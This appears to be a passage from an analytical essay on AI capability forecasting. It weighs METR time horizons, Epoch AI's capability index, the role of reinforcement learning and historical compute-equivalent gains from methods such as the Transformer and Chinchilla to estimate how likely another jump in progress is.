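The two-curve forecast has also performed badly. On METR's older trend, the horizon doubles every seven months, so it would grow from 162 minutes in November 2025 to about four and a half hours in April 2026. The forecast by Ge and colleagues should be close to that, because the two agree until July. Globaia's figure for that April is about 17 hours. METR's revised tasks account for some of the difference, but they lengthened GPT-5's horizon by only 55%. The horizon therefore grew much faster than either curve predicted, before the curves were supposed to diverge.

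After June 2026, horizons were too long for METR's tasks to measure, and the ECI is a reasonable substitute for that period. The summer lull in Epoch AI's data seemed to fit the forecast, but scores rose above the trend line again in the autumn. If the reasoning curve had its midpoint in June 2026, its percentage growth should also have been slowing for months before then, but the record ECI score rose somewhat faster in those months than it had a year earlier.

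### Whether reinforcement learning kept progress going

Epoch AI warned in May 2025 that growth in compute could slow, and that progress could slow as a result. It was probably right about compute at xAI, if xAI's chart is accurate, but outsiders can't check whether it was right about the other companies. Progress did not slow within the year. On Ord's exchange rates, compute-driven progress should have slowed by half once reinforcement learning caught up with pretraining, but the ECI shows no comparable slowdown.

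The catch-up may have taken longer at the other companies. If reinforcement learning grew tenfold every six months instead of every four, it would have equalled pretraining in about May 2026, or in late 2026 if it began from the lower starting point. In that case, a slowdown may still be ahead. The catch-up may also have ended on time while something else sustained the pace, such as better base models, better training problems or the help that researchers now get from AI systems.

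Continued progress therefore doesn't prove that reinforcement learning is its cause. A summary on Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page describes the recent acceleration as "driven by reasoning models". That fairly describes which models lie on the steeper line, but a reasoning model from 2026 also differs from o1 in its pretraining, its data and the length of its answers. Epoch AI's trend data also contain no recent comparison group of models without reasoning training.

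In the experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the larger model scored higher than the small one with much less reinforcement learning. The researchers used the same method on both, but the larger model started from a better base. Someone who saw only the two final scores, and knew that both models had received the training, might wrongly conclude that the method had improved.

If a company stopped increasing its compute for reinforcement learning and its models still improved, that would not show that reinforcement learning had stopped mattering. Better training can raise scores at the same amount of compute, as using more precise numbers did. To separate these effects, developers would have to publish scores for one base model after different amounts of reinforcement learning, on AIME and other tests. Ord knew of no such results from OpenAI for any test other than AIME.

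### What remains of the temporary faster trend

The simplest version of this explanation predicted that progress would return to its old pace in 2025 or 2026, once the easy increases in reinforcement learning compute ran out. By late 2026 that had not happened. It is still true that no developer can increase a major part of its training budget a thousandfold every year. The mistake was assuming that slower growth in reinforcement learning compute would soon slow progress as a whole.

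A weaker version remains plausible, in which reinforcement learning gave a large but temporary boost in 2024 and 2025 and other improvements replaced it as it faded. METR's guess that AI assistance produced most of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's models would fit this account. The ECI line would look the same as if reinforcement learning had driven the faster pace throughout.

The predicted slowdown could also still come, since *METR time horizons now 10x year* allowed for one as late as 2027. If the ECI's growth fell back to 6 or 8 points a year by then, and companies reported that reinforcement learning was growing no faster than the rest of their compute, the explanation that the speedup is temporary would look much stronger. Another year of growth at 14 points or more would make it hard to defend as an explanation of overall progress, though it could still be right about the contribution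 of reinforcement learning.

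## Historical evidence: earlier advances in method and the chance of another jump

Other new methods had greatly improved language models all at once before reasoning-model training did. If such advances come fairly often, another may arrive by the time the gains from reinforcement learning run out, but if they are rare, the pace of progress since 2024 is a poor guide to later years.

### How large the earlier advances were

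Nearly all current language models are Transformers, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Transformers replaced LSTMs, which process text one word at a time and carry forward a compressed memory of the earlier words. A Transformer can access any earlier word directly, and it processes whole passages in parallel during training.

Two more advances came in early 2022. OpenAI made InstructGPT by fine-tuning GPT-3 on examples of people following instructions and then rewarding answers that people preferred, a method called instruction tuning. DeepMind's Chinchilla model showed that developers had been dividing their compute badly between model size and training text. They had followed a 2020 rule that favored larger models over more text, and DeepMind got better results by increasing both in equal proportion.

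Three studies express these advances as compute-equivalent gains. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used published results from 231 models and found that the Transformer lowered the avoidable part of a model's prediction error by 4.6%. Because that error falls slowly as compute increases, an older design would have needed about seven times as much compute to do as well. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small LSTMs and Transformers and extrapolated the results to larger ones.

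Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, covered techniques that developers apply after pretraining. They often measured a technique's gain by finding a small model that, with the technique, beat a larger one without it. For example, a version of Google's PaLM with 62 billion weights, prompted to reason step by step, beat the version with 540 billion on some arithmetic tests, so the prompting helped there about as much as making the model nine times larger.

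| Advance | Date | Compute-equivalent gain | Task | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 7.2× (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7) | Predicting text | Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues |
| Transformer | 2017 | 61× | English–French translation | Hernandez and Brown, quoted by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues |
| Transformer | 2017 | 77× at 2017 compute, 352× at 2023 compute | Predicting text | Gundlach and colleagues |
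| Step-by-step prompting | 2022 | Over 9× on many tests, less on others | Arithmetic, common sense, symbol puzzles | Davidson and colleagues |
| Instruction tuning | 2022 | Over 3,900×, over 130× or none | Following instructions, some other language tests, many others | Davidson and colleagues |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 2× to 4× | Predicting text | Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues |
| Reasoning-model training | 2024 | About 10× (1 to 100) | Mathematics and science tests | Epoch AI |

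These figures are hard to compare, even though they share a unit. The same instruction tuning helped as much as thousands of times more compute on one kind of task but didn't help on many others. Davidson and colleagues warn that a gain equivalent to five times more training compute on one benchmark may be less useful overall than actually using five times more, which tends to improve everything. The estimates also leave out running costs. Step-by-step prompting makes answers up to 10 times as expensive, and reasoning models can cost more still, while Chinchilla's rule produced smaller models that were cheaper to run.

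Epoch AI judged that reasoning-model training plausibly brought a larger gain than the Transformer, at least on the benchmarks it used. However, its range of 1 to 100 contains Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' entire interval for the Transformer, so the two estimates don't show which gain was larger. If Gundlach and colleagues are right about the Transformer at 2023 compute, reasoning-model training was by far the smaller advance. It is probably one of the three or four largest advances since 2017, but its rank among them is unclear.

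Another way to compare the advances is in months of ordinary progress. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that better methods halve the compute needed for a given result about every eight months, so a $g$-fold reduction in compute equals $8\log_2 g$ months of progress. The Transformer equals almost two years of progress in methods and Chinchilla 8 to 16 months, as Epoch AI also reports. A tenfold gain would equal 27 months, though this conversion is loose because the eight-month figure covers only pretraining.

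### A few large steps or many small ones

The eight-month figure seems to describe a steady stream of improvements, but the steadiness is an assumption. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues modelled prediction error as

$$L = \frac{A}{N_{\text{eff}}^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D_{\text{eff}}^{\beta}}, \qquad N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{n(Y - Y_0)}, \quad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{d(Y - Y_0)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ the amount of training text and $Y$ the year a model came out. The formula treats better methods as equivalent to enlarging the model and its training text by a factor that grows at a fixed rate each year. A curve of this form can't show individual jumps, even if all the progress came in two of them. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend experiments to measure the effect of particular innovations.

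They did test for a single change in the pace of progress, trying the start of each year from 2016 to 2020 as the possible date. Only 2017, the year of the Transformer, showed a pronounced difference. Progress was only slightly faster after the other dates, so they saw no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, though they had too little data to rule out a weaker one.

Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements from a small Transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same error. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. All of them together, including the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate gains would predict 21.7. Improvements evidently overlap, so multiplying their separate gains overstates the total.

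Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers at several sizes, up to 29 million weights. The Transformer's lead over the LSTM grew with compute, while a modern Transformer's lead over one without four later improvements hardly changed. Extrapolated to 2023 compute, about 10²² operations, the total gain over the LSTM was 3,360×, the product of 352× from the switch to the Transformer, 3.7× from Chinchilla and 2.6× from everything else they counted. The Transformer and Chinchilla make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Gundlach and colleagues describe this history as "more punctuated than smooth exponential trends would suggest".

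A single large advance can look like steady progress. Developers used about four times as much compute each year, and the Transformer's advantage over older designs grew with scale, so its measured gain kept growing without further inventions. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever larger Transformers, all built to the same improved design. Their efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but is always twice that of an ordinary Transformer.

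The same thing could have happened after 2024. If reasoning-model training helps larger models more, that one invention could produce a lasting faster trend without another invention. Gundlach and colleagues mention reinforcement learning as a possible case but did not study it. The matched pairs of models from 2024 and 2025 don't support this idea, because the lead from reasoning training stayed about the same in most of them, but those comparisons are rough.

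The extrapolation is the weak point of their study. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho points out that the LSTM experiments used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations. Extrapolating to 2023 compute means extending the trend line more than 100,000-fold, so a small error in its slope changes the answer a lot. LSTMs might also have scaled better if developers had spent as many years tuning them as they spent on Transformers.

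Ho is just as critical of the 2024 study, on which he was first author. It assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given date, which he calls clearly false. One critic estimates that correcting for this could reduce the growth rate by up to a factor of nine.

Ho also thinks that much of what researchers have called algorithmic progress was better data, and he credits Beren Millidge with the best argument for this. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Millidge guesses that Llama 2, an older Meta model, would beat Alibaba's newer Qwen3 at recalling obscure forum posts from 2008 or the patterns of internet spam. Nobody tests for this, and newer models look more efficient partly because developers have replaced such text with material closer to what the tests measure. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data. Data improvements probably arrive in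 many small pieces, which would make progress smoother than they suggest.

For reasoning models, the effects of data and method are hard to separate. A large collection of math problems with known answers was much less useful before developers had a method for training a model on its own attempts.

### What the growth rates measure

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum post, compares three published growth rates: the eight-month halving time, Amodei's guess of 4× a year, and a figure of 3× a year from *The Price of Progress*. These imply similar halving times of 8, 6 and 7.5 months, but they measure different things. The first is for the compute needed to predict text equally well, the second for the cost of training a model of a given quality, and the third for the price users pay to run one. Their similarity is therefore only weak evidence for any of them.

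Estimates that include post-training are much higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, tracks the smallest amount of training compute used to match levels of capability that earlier models had reached. Between 2023 and 2025 that amount fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year, depending on how the levels are averaged. This is the pace at which followers catch up. Leading developers could be advancing more slowly, since copying a stronger model's answers helps a follower more than a leader.

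A reader of the post objected that the estimate is inflated because later models are more likely to have had reasoning training. The author replied that this was like complaining that later models in an older study used the Transformer, since progress consists of adopting better methods. He allowed one difference, that a reasoning model may save training compute by using more compute on each answer. Apart from that, the reply seems right about the past. A forecast, however, depends on whether the 2023–2025 rate includes an unusually large advance that won't recur within the next two years.

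### Two forecasts from the same data

Suppose an index of AI capability stood at 100 in September 2018 and rose 6 points a year, reaching 136 in September 2024. A new method then added 16 points over two years on top of the usual 12, so the index reached 164 in September 2026. These numbers are invented, but the growth rates before and after the new method resemble those of the ECI.

One forecaster extends the last two years' trend of 14 points a year and predicts 192 for September 2028. Another uses the average over all eight years, 8 points a year, and predicts 180. They have the same data and differ only in how they interpret the new method.

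| Assumption | Pace after September 2026 | Index in September 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| The method was a single event and its gains are used up | 6 points a year | 176 |
| Such methods arrive about once in eight years | 8 points a year on average | 180 |
| The recent pace lasts | 14 points a year | 192 |
| The eight-year average continues and another jump comes on top | 8 points a year, plus 16 | 196 |

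The last row counts part of the jump twice, because the eight-year average already includes 2 points a year from new methods. A forecaster who is certain of another jump by 2028 should add its 16 points to the ordinary 6 a year, which gives 192. The double counting adds only 4 points here, but it would add more if large advances were common. If a jump of this size had come every two years, the long-run average would be 14 points a year, and the forecaster would count all 16 points twice.

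The forecast of 180 is a good average, but the index is unlikely to end there. At a rate of one new method every eight years, most two-year periods contain none, and in those the index ends at 176. When a method arrives early enough to have its full effect, the index ends near 192.

Forecasters face the same choice with METR's time horizon. The series starts with GPT-2 in 2019, so METR's original doubling time of seven months already reflects instruction tuning, Chinchilla and the first reasoning models. Adding a typical jump to that trend would count such advances twice. Forecasters who use the four-month doubling time of the later data assume that reasoning-model training will keep producing gains, or that something will replace it in time. Over two years, the horizon would grow about 11-fold at the slower rate and 64-fold at the faster one.

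The ECI's records start in 2022 and contain only one clear jump, so we can't use them to estimate how often jumps occur.

### Whether anyone can predict the next advance

Amodei expects improvements in method to continue because they always have. He uses "shifting the curve" to describe anything that makes training more efficient. After a twofold improvement, a company can spend $5 million on a model whose coding score used to cost $10 million. He writes that companies spend the savings on a better model, so efficiency gains lead to faster progress. His team estimated in 2020 that such improvements raised efficiency 1.68× a year, well below his 2025 guess of 4×.

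He puts reasoning-model training under a separate heading, "shifting the paradigm", so his 4× a year may exclude it. Adding a jump to that figure would then not necessarily double-count anything. But he gives no rate for paradigm shifts, saying only that they happen "every once in a while". His essay's one example is the move from scaling pretraining, between 2020 and 2023, to scaling reinforcement learning in 2024, which isn't enough to estimate how often such shifts happen.

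Ge and colleagues are more sceptical. They think METR's exponential forecast assumes that new breakthroughs will keep arriving. They agree that breakthroughs have been common over the past decade but see "no guarantee" that this will continue. In their view, forecasting AI depends on whether another advance as large as reasoning is coming. They say answering that requires knowledge of the field, and they leave it to others.

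They also offer a theorem that if capability is the product of several S-curves with evenly spaced midpoints, it grows roughly exponentially until the last technology matures and then levels off. A long exponential record is therefore compatible with a plateau soon afterwards. But each S-curve in the theorem is already growing exponentially long before its midpoint, so technologies nobody has invented yet contribute to growth from the start, and overall growth slows every time one of them matures. Reasoning-model training did nothing for released models before 2024, so the theorem is a poor model of how new methods arrive, although the general warning that a plateau can follow a long exponential record doesn't depend on it.

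Nobody needs to know the date of the next advance to estimate its probability. Counting the Transformer, instruction tuning, Chinchilla and reasoning-model training gives four large advances in the ten years from 2017 to 2026. If they arrive at random at a constant rate of 0.4 a year, the chance of at least one in the next two years is

$$1 - e^{-0.4 \times 2} \approx 55\%$$

Counting only the Transformer and reasoning-model training lowers the two-year chance to 33%. Even if everyone agreed on the list, four events are too few to estimate the rate precisely. With a standard 95% interval for the rate, the two-year chance ranges from 20% to 87%. Starting the count in the year of the Transformer also raises the estimate. On the other hand, far more people now work on new methods than in 2017, and AI systems help them. The historical record makes another jump within a few years quite plausible,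 but it doesn't justify forecasting one for a particular year.

### The leaps of 2025 and 2026

Scores on individual benchmarks have jumped again since the first reasoning models, without any publicly known change of method as large as the one in 2024. ARC-AGI-3 tests players on small interactive environments whose rules they have to work out, and people can solve every environment. According to ARC Prize, the highest-scoring frontier model got 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September.

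Those scores use ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. With another harness, which used OpenAI's features for managing long contexts, Astra scored 99.9% on the same day. The 37-point difference came from the software around the model, so only the standard scores are useful for measuring progress over time.

The other leap was on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that the best score was about 5% at the launch in July 2025 and that Astra scored 97.6% fourteen months later. The two scores are not strictly comparable because, between them, Epoch AI found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to a corrected set of 43. Faulty problems may have lowered the first score, but they can't explain most of a 93-point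 rise.

The S-curve formula helps show how surprising these leaps were. On a test as steep as Mock AIME, going from 5% to 97.6% takes a gain of about 21 ECI points. At the trend rate of 14 points a year, ECI rises about 16 points in fourteen months. Epoch AI also rates Astra at 170 in mathematics and 166 overall, and this four-point difference could account for most of the remainder. The FrontierMath leap is therefore close to what steady progress would produce.

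The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores is harder to explain this way. If the test were as steep as Mock AIME, the rise would take about 18 ECI points, but the trend provided only six or seven between March and September. The test may be nearly three times as steep, which could happen if its environments are all about equally difficult. Models may also have improved at this kind of task much faster than at others, perhaps because developers worked on it. The scores alone can't separate these possibilities.

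Neither leap came with a comparable jump in the composite index. In mid-September, Epoch AI listed Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and Astra at 166, about a point above the trend line and less than four points above the June record. The record rose 6.6 points on the day OpenAI released o1-preview.

Models can now pass a cluster of expert scores without a new method. At the current pace, they can pass several scores of similar difficulty within about six months, as in the worked example with three invented thresholds. At the older pace of 6 points a year, the rise on FrontierMath alone would have taken about three and a half years. The new training of 2024 may still be responsible for these later leaps, because it may have sped up progress.

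There are two reasons for caution. Developers publish little about their training, so a new method could have contributed to Astra's scores without outsiders knowing. The ECI also depends on tests that haven't yet been mastered, so as models master more tests, it becomes less able to register a jump by the most capable ones. Even so, a sudden rise in the ECI across several kinds of task would be much better evidence of a new method than another cluster of expert-level scores.
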